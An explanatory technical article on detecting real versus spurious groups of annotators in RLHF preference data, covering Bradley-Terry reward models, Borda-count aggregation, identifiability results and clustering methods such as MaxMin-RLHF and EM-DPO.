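# Finding groups in human preference data, and telling real groups from spurious ones

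## What a group of annotators is supposed to show

Developers train AI chatbots partly on human judgement. They start with a language model that can continue any text, ask people to judge its answers, and adjust it until it gives more answers of the kind those people prefer. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the people who judge the answers are called annotators. An annotator may compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, or rate a single answer on a scale such as 0 to 100.

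People can't judge every answer a chatbot might give, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, on the judgements they have. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number for how much people would prefer that answer. Developers then train the chatbot to favour answers with high numbers. Most reward models merge the judgements of all the annotators, but some developers sort annotators into groups and learn each group's preferences separately. The members of a group may share preferences, or they may share only something else about the way they answered.

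### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a rule that turns the gap between two scores into a chance of winning. If r(A) is the score of answer A and r(B) the score of answer B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the gap between the two scores. If A has a score of 1.5 and B has a score of 0.5, the gap is 1 and A should win 73% of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding ten to both scores doesn't change the prediction, because it depends only on the gap.

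Training applies the rule in reverse, inferring scores from choices. The penalty for each recorded comparison is log(1 + e^(−gap)), where the gap is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected one's. If two answers' scores differ by 1, the penalty is 0.31 when the annotator chose the higher-scored answer and 1.31 when they chose the other. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the total penalty. If 73 of 100 annotators pick A over B, the total is lowest when A's score is about 1 higher than B's.

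Different groups of annotators can produce the same 73 out of 100, though, and therefore the same fitted gap. All of them might lean towards A and pick it about three times in four, or 73 might pick A every time while the other 27 always pick B. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), explains that the standard method treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noisy readings of one shared truth. The survey also describes an extreme case in which each annotator makes a single comparison. A population that is indifferent between two answers then produces the same data as one that divides evenly between strong and opposite preferences.

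### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gave the name "hidden context" to any information that affects a judgement but is not an input to the reward model. The annotator's identity is the obvious example, since developers usually pool judgements anonymously. The term also covers momentary lapses of judgement and differences in instructions. If a developer asks for the most helpful answer in one batch and the least harmful in another, then merges the batches, the reward model does not receive the question each annotator was answering.

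Their main result concerns how a single score per answer settles such conflicts. A reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that dates from the eighteenth century. The Borda count of an answer is its chance of winning a comparison, averaged over the answers it could meet. The proof that Halpern and colleagues give is short. At the best fit, the win rate that the scores predict for an answer, averaged over its rivals, has to equal the rate at which it really won, because otherwise moving its score up or down would improve the fit. The predicted rate rises with the score. So whichever answer has the higher average win rate ends up with the higher score. (They trace the underlying identity back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, well before anyone trained a chatbot.)

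An example in the appendix of Siththaranjan and colleagues' paper shows how the majority's choice can lose. If we restate it in terms of people, annotators rank three answers as follows:

| Share of annotators | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | A | B | C |
| 30% | B | C | A |
| 10% | C | B | A |

A is the first choice of 60% of annotators, and it beats B and C by 60 to 40 each. B loses to A but beats C by 90 to 10. A wins an average of 60% of the time against its two rivals and B wins 65%, so B gets the higher score. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these shares puts B about 0.15 above A, which predicts that B wins 54% of their direct contests, although A won 60% of them in the data. A developer couldn't tell from the final scores that most annotators ranked A first, or that the rest ranked it last or nearly last.

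A minority can also lose. In a hypothetical example from the same paper, a chatbot advises American students on college admissions, and most of the feedback comes from high-income students. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, a federal aid programme for low-income students, so the trained chatbot mentions the grants less. The students who needed the information lose much more than the small amount the majority gains.

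The theorem assumes unlimited data, every pair compared equally often, and freedom to give each answer any score. Real reward models have none of these, so the Borda count only approximates what they learn, and the approximation can be poor. Halpern and colleagues report that in simple linear reward models, an answer that every annotator prefers to its rival can still score lower, because one set of parameters has to produce all the scores.

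Hidden context need not involve different kinds of people, which may be the most useful thing about the idea for finding groups. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested it on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which annotators had judged some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They trained reward models that return a spread of scores for each answer, and measured how much of the variation in scores the answers accounted for. In one version, the share was 0.89 for the helpfulness judgements alone, 0.77 for harmlessness alone, and 0.53 for the two combined. The setting is partly artificial, since the researchers had a language model, GPT-3.5, relabel a random half of the data under the opposite objective, but the fall to 0.53 still came from combining answers to two different questions. A low share is evidence that something unrecorded affects the judgements, but it doesn't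 identify what that is.

### Why developers sort annotators

There is seldom enough data to train a separate reward model for each person, which is the natural alternative to a single model that may hide disagreement. PRISM, a public dataset that records which annotator gave each judgement, has 1,500 participants from 75 countries (*Hidden Consensus*, 2026). In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) trained a reward model on 26,876 comparisons from 1,391 of them, about 19 per person. That is very little data for learning someone's preferences across everything a chatbot might discuss.

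*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) gives some direct evidence, though from labelling sentiment and emotion in text rather than from chatbot preferences. The study trained one model per annotator and found that annotators with few labels produced weak models, which made the combined result worse. Models for clusters of annotators who tended to agree did better. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) presents clustering as a compromise between a model for each user, which is impractical, and a single model for all users, which is not optimal.

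Grouping annotators lets a developer pool their data. If 300 annotators who each made 19 comparisons want the same things, together they supply 5,700 comparisons, which may be enough to train something useful. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) points out that very fine clusters run short of data, while coarse ones can hide differences among their members. Pooling helps only if the annotators want the same things, not if they merely use the rating scale in the same way.

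### What goes into a rating

To see how people with the same preferences can give different answers, it helps to write down what a rating consists of:

rating = threshold term + noise scale × preference score + error

Annotator i's rating of answer j is y(i,j) = b(i) + a(i) × u(i,j) + e(i,j). The preference score u(i,j) is how much the annotator prefers the answer, and it is the only part that a reward model should capture. The threshold term b(i) reflects how strong a quality must be before the annotator gives a high rating, so a strict annotator has a low b(i). The noise scale a(i) sets how closely the ratings follow the annotator's preferences. If the errors e(i,j) have the same spread for everyone, an annotator with a small noise scale gives ratings that are mostly error.

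Researchers use similar equations. Raj fits one to PRISM's 0-to-100 ratings, with an offset and a slope for each annotator. All annotators share one reward in that model, whereas the equation above allows each person their own preference score. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, apply a Rasch model, from psychological and educational testing, to a corpus in which 11,143 people answered ten questions about social media comments. Their model has terms for the annotator's severity (a threshold), how hateful the comment is, how hard the question is to endorse, and the step from one response category to the next. It has no noise scale.

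The term for the question is needed because the short equation omits the task. Annotators rate only what a developer assigns to them, so someone given angry political prompts and someone given recipes will have different average ratings whatever their tastes. Annotators may also read the question differently. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) give the example of the word "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another actionable. All three can be careful, consistent and honest and still disagree, because they are rating different qualities. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) draws a similar list from psychology, where people with the same evidence may disagree because they define the problem differently, weigh the cues differently or apply different thresholds. A fuller equation would therefore make the preference score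 depend on the question as the annotator understood it.

Now suppose the annotator compares A with B and picks whichever would have received the higher rating. The difference between the two ratings is

a(i) × (u(i,A) − u(i,B)) + (e(i,A) − e(i,B))

The threshold term is the same in both ratings, so it cancels. Suppose two annotators both have preference scores of 3 for A and 2 for B, and a noise scale of 1. One has a threshold term of 4 and, leaving error aside, rates the answers 7 and 6. The other has a threshold term of 1 and rates them 4 and 3. Clustering on the raw ratings could easily separate these two, even though they favour A to the same degree in a comparison. This is an old argument for asking people to rank things instead of scoring them, and *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018) discusses it. Raj's results agree with the algebra. Compared with using one offset and slope for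 everybody, personal offsets and slopes cut the error in predicting PRISM ratings by 8.58% but left the share of correctly predicted comparisons unchanged at 68.34%.

An annotator's threshold cancels out only if it is the same for both answers, and an annotator who is strict about swearing will penalise only the answer that contains it. A "no clear preference" button also brings a threshold back in, since people differ in how much better one answer must be before they will choose it.

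The noise scale does not cancel in comparisons. In *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019) make the chance of choosing one item over another a function of the gap in scores times each person's noise scale, where a higher value means more accurate choices. With the logistic function and every noise scale set to 1, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. If annotators all prefer A to B by a gap of 1, the logistic version has them picking A 95% of the time at a noise scale of 3, 73% at 1 and 55% at 0.2. Comparisons alone depend on the product of noise scale and gap, so a careless annotator with strong preferences and a careful one with weak preferences can leave identical records. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, adds that using one number per person is a simplification because it stays fixed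 across all contexts, while someone may follow their own preferences much more closely when judging recipes than when judging tax advice.

### Three explanations for a cluster

Suppose an algorithm has divided some annotators into two clusters. Their preference scores may really come in two kinds: many annotators want short answers, many want long ones, and few are in between. Each cluster is then a preference group, a set of annotators who share preferences that differ from those of other annotators. Much of the literature assumes this. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) states that modelling several hidden types of user "identifies distinct preference clusters", which is true if the types exist. But mixture models assume that the judgements come from K unseen types (in *MiCRo* (2025), each type has its own Bradley-Terry model),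 so a fit with K set to 2 will describe two types whether or not they exist.

Preferences may also vary without forming groups. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), each annotator has weights on a few shared reward functions, and the weights can take any values that sum to one. If one function rewards brevity, another rewards thoroughness, and annotators' weights on brevity are spread evenly from 0 to 1, an algorithm set to find two clusters would split them near the middle. Annotators at 0.49 and 0.51 would be in different clusters although they want almost the same thing, and the one at 0.51 would share a cluster with someone at 0.99. The average weight on brevity would be about 0.25 in one cluster and 0.75 in the other, and a separate reward model for each could well predict choices better than one model for all, even though there aren't two kinds of annotator.

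Clusters can also appear when all annotators have the same preference scores. They may come from differences in thresholds, noise scales, the prompts each person received or how each person read the question. Chance error alone is enough to produce them, because an algorithm set to return two clusters will split the annotators even if they differ only by chance.

A spurious group is a cluster whose separation from the rest comes from how annotators produced the ratings, or how developers collected and processed them, rather than from what its members prefer. If preferences do not differ, every cluster is spurious, and training a reward model for each one only divides the data. A cluster can also be a slice of a continuum of preferences. Its members do want somewhat different things from other annotators, so it is not spurious, but the algorithm determines the number of slices and where to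 cut. Real datasets probably contain a mixture of these cases. For example, a cluster of strict annotators may also lean slightly towards cautious answers, and the question is then how much of its separation comes from preferences.

This definition is hard to apply when annotators read a question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues treat different readings as a measurement failure, to be fixed with a better question rather than a separate model for each reading. By the definition above, a cluster of people who took "helpful" to mean "supportive" is spurious. But some of them may have read the word that way because they want support from a chatbot. The existing ratings can't show whether they did, so a developer who needs to know has to ask the same people again in clearer words.

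## What data are needed before groups can be found

Some common ways of collecting preferences leave groups unidentifiable, meaning that data of that kind can't determine the groups, however many people take part. One is the extreme case that Halpern and colleagues describe, in which each annotator makes a single comparison.

### One comparison per annotator

In the 2025 revision of *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (2024), Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis give a short proof that groups are unidentifiable in this case. They describe each answer by a list of features, such as how short it is or how warm its tone is, and each annotator by a list of weights on those features. An annotator's score for an answer is the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight. If one annotator has weights b (unrelated to the threshold term b(i) in the rating equation),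 an annotator with weights −b has the opposite preferences.

Suppose half the annotators have weights b and half have −b, and that b scores answer A 1.39 higher than answer B. By the Bradley-Terry formula, annotators with b pick A 80% of the time and those with −b, for whom the gap is −1.39, pick it 20% of the time, which averages to 50%. Because the logistic curve is symmetric, the same cancellation happens for any gap, so every pair of answers splits 50 to 50. The split would be the same if b were ten times larger, or if all the annotators were indifferent. When each annotator supplies only one comparison, adding more annotators cannot distinguish these cases.

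The same problem arises when the split is uneven. If 60% of annotators have b and 40% have −b, A wins 56% of the time. A also wins 56% of the time if 20% have b and the other 80% are indifferent, and the two populations have the same win rates on every other pair. In general, one comparison per annotator can't distinguish indifferent annotators from equal numbers of annotators with opposite preferences. A population whose preferences spread continuously on both sides of indifference will contain many annotators with opposite preferences.

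The lemma in the paper covers one two-way comparison per annotator. A single example proves it, because a distribution of preferences is identifiable only if no other distribution could have produced the same data. The paper's claims go further. It calls two-way comparisons "fundamentally insufficient for learning diverse user preferences, regardless of dataset size", and the 2026 abstract by Chidambaram and colleagues extends the result to any finite amount of data per user. The proof doesn't cover a second comparison from the same person, which matters a great deal.

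### Three options instead of two

The remedy that Chidambaram and colleagues propose is to ask each annotator for the best of three answers. Add an answer C to the example, and suppose that it scores the same as B for everyone. With three options, the chance of choosing A is

e^score(A) / (e^score(A) + e^score(B) + e^score(C))

If B and C score 0, annotators with b, for whom A scores 1.39, choose A 67% of the time. Annotators with −b, for whom A scores −1.39, choose it 11% of the time. The average is 39%, whereas indifferent annotators would choose A 33% of the time. The two halves no longer cancel, because a share that starts at one third can rise further than it can fall.

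A united population that mildly liked A might also choose it 39% of the time. But it would choose A's opposite less than a third of the time, while the divided population would choose A's opposite 39% of the time too. By varying the answers on offer, a developer can in principle work back to the whole distribution of weights. Fox and colleagues proved this in econometrics in 2012, and Chidambaram and colleagues restate the theorem. One choice from each of an unlimited number of annotators is enough if:

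- each choice offers at least three answers;
- the answers' features vary in every direction, by small amounts as well as large ones;
- annotators' weights have no connection with the prompts and answers they receive;
- very large weights are rare enough for the averages of the weights' powers to determine the distribution (normal, uniform and exponential distributions all qualify).

The theorem also assumes that scores are weighted sums of known features and that choices follow the formula above. That formula implies that the odds of choosing A over B stay the same whatever else is on offer. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, a survey by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), notes that critics find this assumption too restrictive. If B and C are nearly the same answer, an indifferent annotator might treat them as one option and choose A half the time. That would raise A's share from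 33% to 50%, a larger rise than the divided population produced. So an excess of votes for A is evidence of opposing groups only if the formula is about right.

Chidambaram and colleagues also ran a simulation with three artificial personalities, two of them exact opposites, in which each simulated annotator made one choice. They sorted the annotators with EM-DPO, their own mixture method. With two-way choices, the models predicted the two opposite personalities' preferences 51.5% and 55% of the time, little better than chance. With three-way choices, they reached 58% for both. Models trained on plentiful data labeled with the true personalities reached 76% and 77%. The improvement from three-way choices is in the direction the theory predicts, though picking one answer of three also gives more information than picking one of two. The improvement is also modest, which isn't surprising, since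 identifiability concerns unlimited data and doesn't guarantee that groups will be easy to find in a real dataset.

### Two answers from the same person

Asking each annotator for two comparisons can also distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one, without a third option. Suppose a developer asks every annotator to choose between a short answer and a long one on each of two prompts. In the divided population, half the annotators choose the short answer with probability 0.8 and half with probability 0.2. In the indifferent population, everyone chooses it with probability 0.5. Short answers win half the comparisons in both populations, but an annotator chooses the same length both times with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 in the first and 0.5 in the second. With 1,000 annotators, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so the 18-point difference would be clear.

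This works only if the developer knows that the same person gave both answers. It also assumes that nothing except preference connects the answers. Someone with no preference who remembers their first choice and repeats it will look consistent, which is a reason to use two different prompts with the same contrast instead of showing one pair twice.

The paper's wider claim about finite data also appears to be false when answers are linked by annotator, at least in the linear model it analyses. Single comparisons can determine the averages of the weights, their cubes and their other odd powers, but not of the even powers, because the logistic curve is symmetric. The even powers are needed to distinguish opposition from indifference, because b and −b have the same positive square, while indifference has a square of zero. Multiplying two answers from the same annotator recovers the even powers.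 Under the other conditions of the three-way theorem, the averages of all the powers determine the distribution of weights. Two linked two-way comparisons per annotator should therefore be enough in principle, given unlimited annotators.

Two answers per annotator are still very weak evidence of what the differences look like, because the share of annotators who give the same answer twice depends only on the mean and variance of their probabilities of choosing the short answer. If those probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1, with no groups, 67% of annotators would give the same answer twice, almost the same as the 68% for two groups. Longer records separate the two cases better. After ten comparisons, 2.6% of annotators in the two-group population would have chosen five short and five long answers, against 9.1% in the evenly spread one. A developer who wants to know whether annotators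 form groups, and not just whether they differ, needs longer records like these.

### If the number of types is known

Suppose a developer has no linked answers but is willing to assume exactly two types of annotator. The chance that A beats B in the pooled data is then

P(A preferred to B) = w × σ(gap₁) + (1 − w) × σ(gap₂)

where w is type 1's share of the annotators, σ is the logistic function, and each type has its own gap. This is a Bradley-Terry mixture, a kind of model that Fang and colleagues call "notoriously difficult to analyze".

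Whether the scores and shares are identifiable depends on how strict a standard one sets. Strict identifiability requires that every possible combination of scores and shares be recoverable. Generic identifiability allows exceptions, provided they are so rare that a combination drawn at random from a continuous range has no chance of being one. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, prove that mixtures of two types are generically identifiable from unlinked pairs if there are at least five items. (Swapping the names of the two types doesn't count as a different solution.)

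Four items aren't enough because they form only six pairs, which give six probabilities, while the model has seven unknowns: three free scores for each type and one share. Five items give ten probabilities for nine unknowns. Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a unique solution, so most of the proof deals with uniqueness. Zhang and colleagues turn the problem into a system of polynomial equations and show that nearly all such systems have as many solutions as one well-behaved example. They check an example by computer algebra and find exactly two solutions, which are the same answer with the types swapped. The result extends to more than five items by adding them one at a time.

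Strict identifiability fails, as Zhang and colleagues show with a counterexample in which infinitely many combinations fit the same probabilities. The same is true of the even split between b and −b, where every pair stays at 50% whatever the size of b. Zhang and colleagues call such cases pathological and suggest that one might assume they don't arise in practice. This is reasonable for exact mirror images, since real groups are unlikely to be exact opposites. Near-opposites are more plausible, and although they can be recovered in theory, this would take a great deal of data because different solutions would give almost the same probabilities.

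The theorem is consistent with the lemma about b and −b because Zhang and colleagues allow exactly two types, while Chidambaram and colleagues allow any distribution of preferences. The restriction to two types excludes most of the alternatives, but a developer can't assume that there are only two. Zhang and colleagues don't resolve the case of more than two types. Their result also assumes that the developer knows the exact preference probability for every pair in a fixed set of items, which requires many annotators to judge the same answers.

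### What a pooled model can hide

A developer who fits one reward model to everybody may get little warning that anything is wrong. *Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure* (2026), a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML, demonstrates this by simulating two groups with opposing preferences over five attributes. A single Bradley-Terry model fitted to all the comparisons has weights close to zero. Its mean squared error is 0.008 on the pooled data but 0.06 to 0.07 within each group. If these are errors in predicted probabilities, the model is typically off by about 9 percentage points for the population and 25 for each group.

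In the simulation, the ratio of within-group error to pooled error rose from 1.08 with no added diversity between the groups to 4.32 with the most diversity tested. At that highest setting, a developer who looked only at the pooled error would see less than a quarter of the within-group error.

It's less clear that the simulation supports the paper's main argument that pooled pairwise data can't identify conflicting groups at any sample size. The simulation fits one model to two groups, which is bound to go badly, and doesn't test whether a two-group model could have recovered them from the same comparisons. A two-group model couldn't recover groups of equal size with exactly opposite preferences, but the theorem of Zhang and colleagues implies that it could recover almost any other pair of groups, given enough data and the correct number of groups. The position paper's argument is stronger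 if nobody knows how many groups there are.

The paper proposes a disclosure standard for research on pluralistic alignment, meaning work on models that should serve people with different values. Researchers would report the composition of the subgroups, the estimated preferences within each one and their uncertainty, the size of the identification gap, and how much the results depend on prior assumptions about the mixture. The last item seems especially useful because a Bayesian method will return group sizes even when the data can't determine them, and those sizes then come largely from the prior.

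### How many comparisons place one annotator

Establishing that two types of annotator exist is easier than working out which type each annotator is. Two answers from each of 1,000 people were plenty to detect the divide in the population above. But if the developer used those two answers to assign each person to a group, tossing a coin when the answers conflicted, 20% of people would end up in the wrong group.

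The table gives the error rate when a developer puts annotators who chose the short answer more than half the time in one group and the rest in the other. The column headings are the two types' probabilities of choosing the short answer.

| Comparisons per annotator | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.55 and 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 30% | 45% |
| 5 | 6% | 16% | 41% |
| 11 | 1% | 8% | 37% |
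| 21 | 0.1% | 3% | 32% |

Only comparisons that help tell the groups apart count towards these totals. The PRISM comparisons described earlier come to about 19 per person, which would be more than enough to separate types at 0.7 and 0.3 if all 19 compared a short answer with a long one. If only five do, 16% of annotators would end up in the wrong group. For types at 0.55 and 0.45, about a third would be in the wrong group even with 21 relevant comparisons each.

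When groups are unequal in size, the smaller one is harder to identify accurately. Suppose 90% of annotators choose the short answer with probability 0.7 and 10% choose it with probability 0.3. After five comparisons, assigning annotators by the majority of their choices still misplaces 16% of each type. Because the first type is much larger, about 64% of those assigned to the smaller group would really belong to the larger one. After 21 comparisons, the figure would be about 20%. A rule that allowed for group sizes would require more than a bare majority of choices before placing anyone in the smaller group, but would miss more of its real members.

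These calculations assume that the developer already knows which contrast separates the types. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons*, study the harder problem of finding the types and their preferences together. They consider n annotators, m items and r types of equal size. Their algorithm places most annotators correctly if the number of comparisons per type is of the order of

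r × max(m, n) × log m × (log n)²

When there are about as many items as annotators, each annotator has to supply roughly r² comparisons, times logarithmic factors, where r is the number of clusters. Finding four clusters instead of two therefore takes about four times as many comparisons from each annotator. Wu and colleagues also find that finding the clusters takes more comparisons than estimating the scores once the clusters are known.

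The formula shows how the data requirement grows, but not its actual size. The theorem behind it contains a factor of 512. With 1,000 annotators, 1,000 items and two types, the theorem requires about 337,000 comparisons per annotator, out of 499,500 possible pairs, to guarantee that at most 14% of each cluster is wrong. An algorithm may do much better than its guarantee, but a developer can't conclude from the theorem that 20 comparisons are enough.

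Predicting preferences may take less data than sorting people into groups. *Preference Completion* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) assumes that everyone's preferences combine the same r dimensions in different proportions. It shows that predicting choices requires about r × (1 + items/annotators) comparisons per annotator, and that this number is also sufficient up to logarithmic factors. With two dimensions and as many items as annotators, that is about four comparisons each, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. A population of r types is a special case of this model, so a developer who only wants good predictions may not need to assign people to types.

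Learning one person's weights from their data alone takes much more data per person. Chidambaram and colleagues show that it takes at least as many varied comparisons as there are features, and a realistic reward model has a great many features. Their result also assumes the annotator's probability of choosing each answer is known, but a single comparison shows only which answer they chose.

### Collecting data that can reveal groups

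A developer who wants to look for groups has to plan for them before collecting judgements. The most important step, and the easiest, is to give each annotator a persistent identifier. A random code is enough, because the identifier only has to link each person's answers. Once the judgements have been pooled anonymously, nobody can restore those links. The main drawback is the risk to privacy. A long record of what someone prefers on political or medical questions may be sensitive even without a name, so the developer has to obtain consent and protect the records.

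With a fixed budget, collecting more answers from each person means sampling fewer people. A developer who can afford 20,000 comparisons might ask 20,000 annotators for one each, 1,000 annotators for 20 each, or 100 annotators for 200 each. The first plan can't distinguish annotators with opposing preferences from annotators who are indifferent. The last would estimate each annotator's preferences accurately, but a group that makes up 5% of the population would have only about five members in the sample. Something like the middle plan seems a sensible default, although the right balance depends on how small a group the developer hopes to find and how sharply its preferences differ from everyone else's.

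When annotators judge the same pairs, the developer can compare their preferences directly. If no two annotators judge the same pair, the developer can compare them only through a model of what different answers have in common, and errors in that model may look like differences in preference. But sharing pairs reduces coverage. When ten people judge each pair, 20,000 comparisons cover 2,000 pairs instead of 20,000. One compromise is to give everyone the same ten pairs and then new pairs for the rest of their time. The ten shared pairs could come from five answers to a single prompt, which is the smallest set that satisfies the theorem of Zhang and colleagues, but ten pairs on different subjects would probably reveal more about general preferences.

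Repeated items help to distinguish people who disagree from people who answer erratically. If two of each annotator's 20 comparisons are repeats, the developer collects 10% fewer new judgements. Annotators may remember their earlier answers, so the repeats should be well separated, and it helps to include some that present the same contrast in new words.

Assigning prompts to annotators at random keeps differences between prompts from being mistaken for differences in preference. Chidambaram and colleagues state that developers do this, and both their algorithm and the three-way theorem depend on a similar assumption. In some datasets, however, annotators wrote their own prompts or chose their topics. Fang and colleagues point out that most of the statistical theory relies on a related assumption, that the choice of items to compare is unrelated to their quality. With random assignment, people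 judge answers to questions they would never have asked, and may not care about the result. A developer could assign the shared items at random and let annotators choose the rest, as long as only the shared items are used to form the groups.

Three-way choices are probably the lowest priority for a developer who can already link several answers to each person. Each judgement requires 50% more reading than a choice between two answers, and what the developer can learn about groups depends on the choice formula. According to Zhang and colleagues, if there are two types, three-way choices reduce the smallest workable number of items only from five to four. Asking annotators to rank all three answers makes better use of the reading, since one ranking contains three comparisons known to come from the same person. A single choice among three is most useful when the developer gets only one judgement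 per person and can't link it to any other, as when a chatbot occasionally asks an anonymous visitor which answer they like best.

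## Methods that sort annotators into groups

Most methods start by guessing either the groups or their reward models, then alternate between training a reward model for each group and finding which model fits each annotator best. Both steps are straightforward, but each needs the other's result, and the developer starts with neither groups nor models, so the first round has to rely on a guess.

### One group per annotator

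Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, do this with K reward models, where the developer chooses K in advance. Each round of their algorithm has two steps:

1. For every annotator, calculate how probable each reward model makes the choices on record, and assign the annotator to the model that makes them most probable.
2. Retrain each reward model on the comparisons of its own annotators.

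Suppose five comparisons each offer a short answer A and a long answer B. For each comparison, group 1's model gives an annotator a 0.7 probability of picking A, and group 2's model gives 0.4. An annotator picks A in four of the five. The probability of that record is 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.072 under the first model and 0.4⁴ × 0.6 = 0.015 under the second, so the method assigns the annotator to group 1 and uses all five comparisons to retrain that group's model. Statisticians call this hard assignment, because the annotator belongs wholly to one group even when the two probabilities are close.

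The method assumes that annotators come in K types, and it requires records of which answers came from the same person. It returns K reward models and a list of members for each. Chakraborty and colleagues then train one chatbot to do as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst. In 2024, Chanwoo Park, Mingyang Liu and colleagues published another hard-assignment method, which Chidambaram and colleagues describe as sorting annotators without building an explicit reward model.

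The main evidence that the sorting works comes from simulated annotators. Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate 60 annotators, 30 in each of two groups, and gave each group a one-sentence instruction. In one dataset, one group chose answers that an elementary school student could easily understand, and the other chose answers that only a PhD student in the field could understand. The second dataset contrasted concise answers with very informative ones, and the third contrasted friendly and funny answers with unfriendly ones. The researchers set the number of groups to two. After the fourth round, the algorithm had put all 60 annotators in the right group, and the researchers report similar results on all three datasets.

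This experiment shows that the algorithm can recover groups when its assumptions hold, but the conditions were very easy. The groups were equal in size and had opposite preferences, and no annotators fell between them. All 30 members of a group were the same language model with the same instruction, so they differed far less than 30 people who like simple answers would. The experiment also can't show how often the algorithm finds groups that aren't there. A simple way to check would be to give all 60 simulated annotators the same instruction and run the algorithm again, still asking for two groups.

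The same simulated annotators do show how ignoring a group can make a reward model less accurate for that group. Chakraborty and colleagues trained a single reward model on both reading-level groups. When the groups were equal in size, it correctly predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When one group outnumbered the other by ten to one, it correctly predicted 72% of the larger group's choices but only 42% of the smaller group's, which is worse than chance.

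### Partial membership

Expectation-maximization, or EM, keeps the two alternating steps but lets an annotator belong partly to several groups. Chidambaram and colleagues' EM-DPO combines it with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without building a reward model first. In DPO, the chatbot's own probabilities supply the scores:

score of answer y = β × log(π(y) / π₀(y))

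Here π(y) is the chance that the chatbot now gives answer y to the prompt, π₀(y) is the chance that it gave that answer before this training, and β is a constant. An answer that has become more likely has a positive score. EM-DPO trains K chatbots, one for each group, and puts these scores into the usual choice formula.

In the first step of each round, the algorithm calculates the probability that annotator i belongs to group k:

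γ(i,k) = η(k) × L(i,k) / (η(1) × L(i,1) + … + η(K) × L(i,K))

L(i,k) is the probability that group k's chatbot gives to all of annotator i's choices, multiplied together as before, and η(k) is the group's current share of the annotators. In the second step, the algorithm sets each share to the average membership,

new η(k) = average of γ(i,k) over all annotators

and trains every chatbot on everybody's comparisons, giving annotator i's comparisons a weight of γ(i,k) in the training of chatbot k.

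In the example above, the annotator's record had a probability of 0.072 under group 1 and 0.015 under group 2. If the groups are the same size, the annotator belongs to group 1 with probability 0.072 / (0.072 + 0.015), or 82%. Their five comparisons then each get a weight of 0.82 in training group 1's chatbot and 0.18 in training group 2's. If group 1 made up only 20% of annotators, the probability that this annotator belongs to it would be 54%.

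A second annotator picked A once in five. If the groups again start with equal shares, this person belongs to group 1 with probability 10%. Group 1's new share is the average of the two annotators' probabilities, 82% and 10%, or 46%. If each group's prediction is set to the weighted rate at which its members picked A, group 1's rises from 0.70 to 0.74 and group 2's falls from 0.40 to 0.30. The next round starts from these numbers.

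When annotators have each made many comparisons, hard and soft assignment give nearly the same result. An annotator who picked A in 16 of 20 comparisons would belong to group 1 with probability 99.8%. This calculation assumes that the 20 answers are independent once the group is known. If many of the prompts were close copies of one another, the algorithm would count the same evidence several times, and the probability would be far too high.

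The two kinds of assignment differ most when records are short, and hard assignment can then produce spurious groups. Suppose every annotator makes five comparisons and is indifferent, picking A with probability one half each time. A hard-assignment algorithm that starts with one model leaning towards A and another leaning equally strongly towards B will put everyone who picked A at least three times in group 1 and everyone else in group 2. On average, members of group 1 picked A 69% of the time and members of group 2 picked it 31% of the time. The next round doesn't move anyone, so the algorithm stops and returns two sharply different groups, even though all the annotators have the same preferences.

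Soft assignment does better from the same starting point, but it converges slowly. If each round fits the rates exactly, the estimates go from 69% and 31% to 63% and 37% after one round, and to 57% and 43% after five. With enough annotators, they would eventually meet at 50%. Chidambaram and colleagues ran five rounds in their experiments, which in this example would leave the estimates 14 or 15 points apart.

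In their larger experiment, the researchers used GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset of national polling results, to simulate 1,500 training annotators from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. Each annotator answered 32 questions. For example, a simulated Mexican who was asked about using the army against drug traffickers supported it with 84% probability, matching the poll. The table gives the percentage of each country's choices that the trained models predicted correctly.

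| Training | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everybody | 68.1 | 73.2 | 75.4 | 75.4 |
| k-means clusters | 70.2 | 71.8 | 74.7 | 76.5 |
| EM-DPO | 71.0 | 71.5 | 74.7 | 76.7 |
| True country labels | 70.3 | 74.0 | 73.8 | 77.9 |

The averages are 73.0% for a single model, 73.5% for EM-DPO and 74.0% for models that used the true labels, so grouping could add little on this measure. Britain, the smallest group, gained the most. EM-DPO looks much better on the reward margin, the average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. In all four countries, its margin was larger than even that of the models that used the true labels. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that EM-DPO may have found structure within the labels. That is possible, but a margin also grows when a model's scores spread out without changing which answer it ranks higher.

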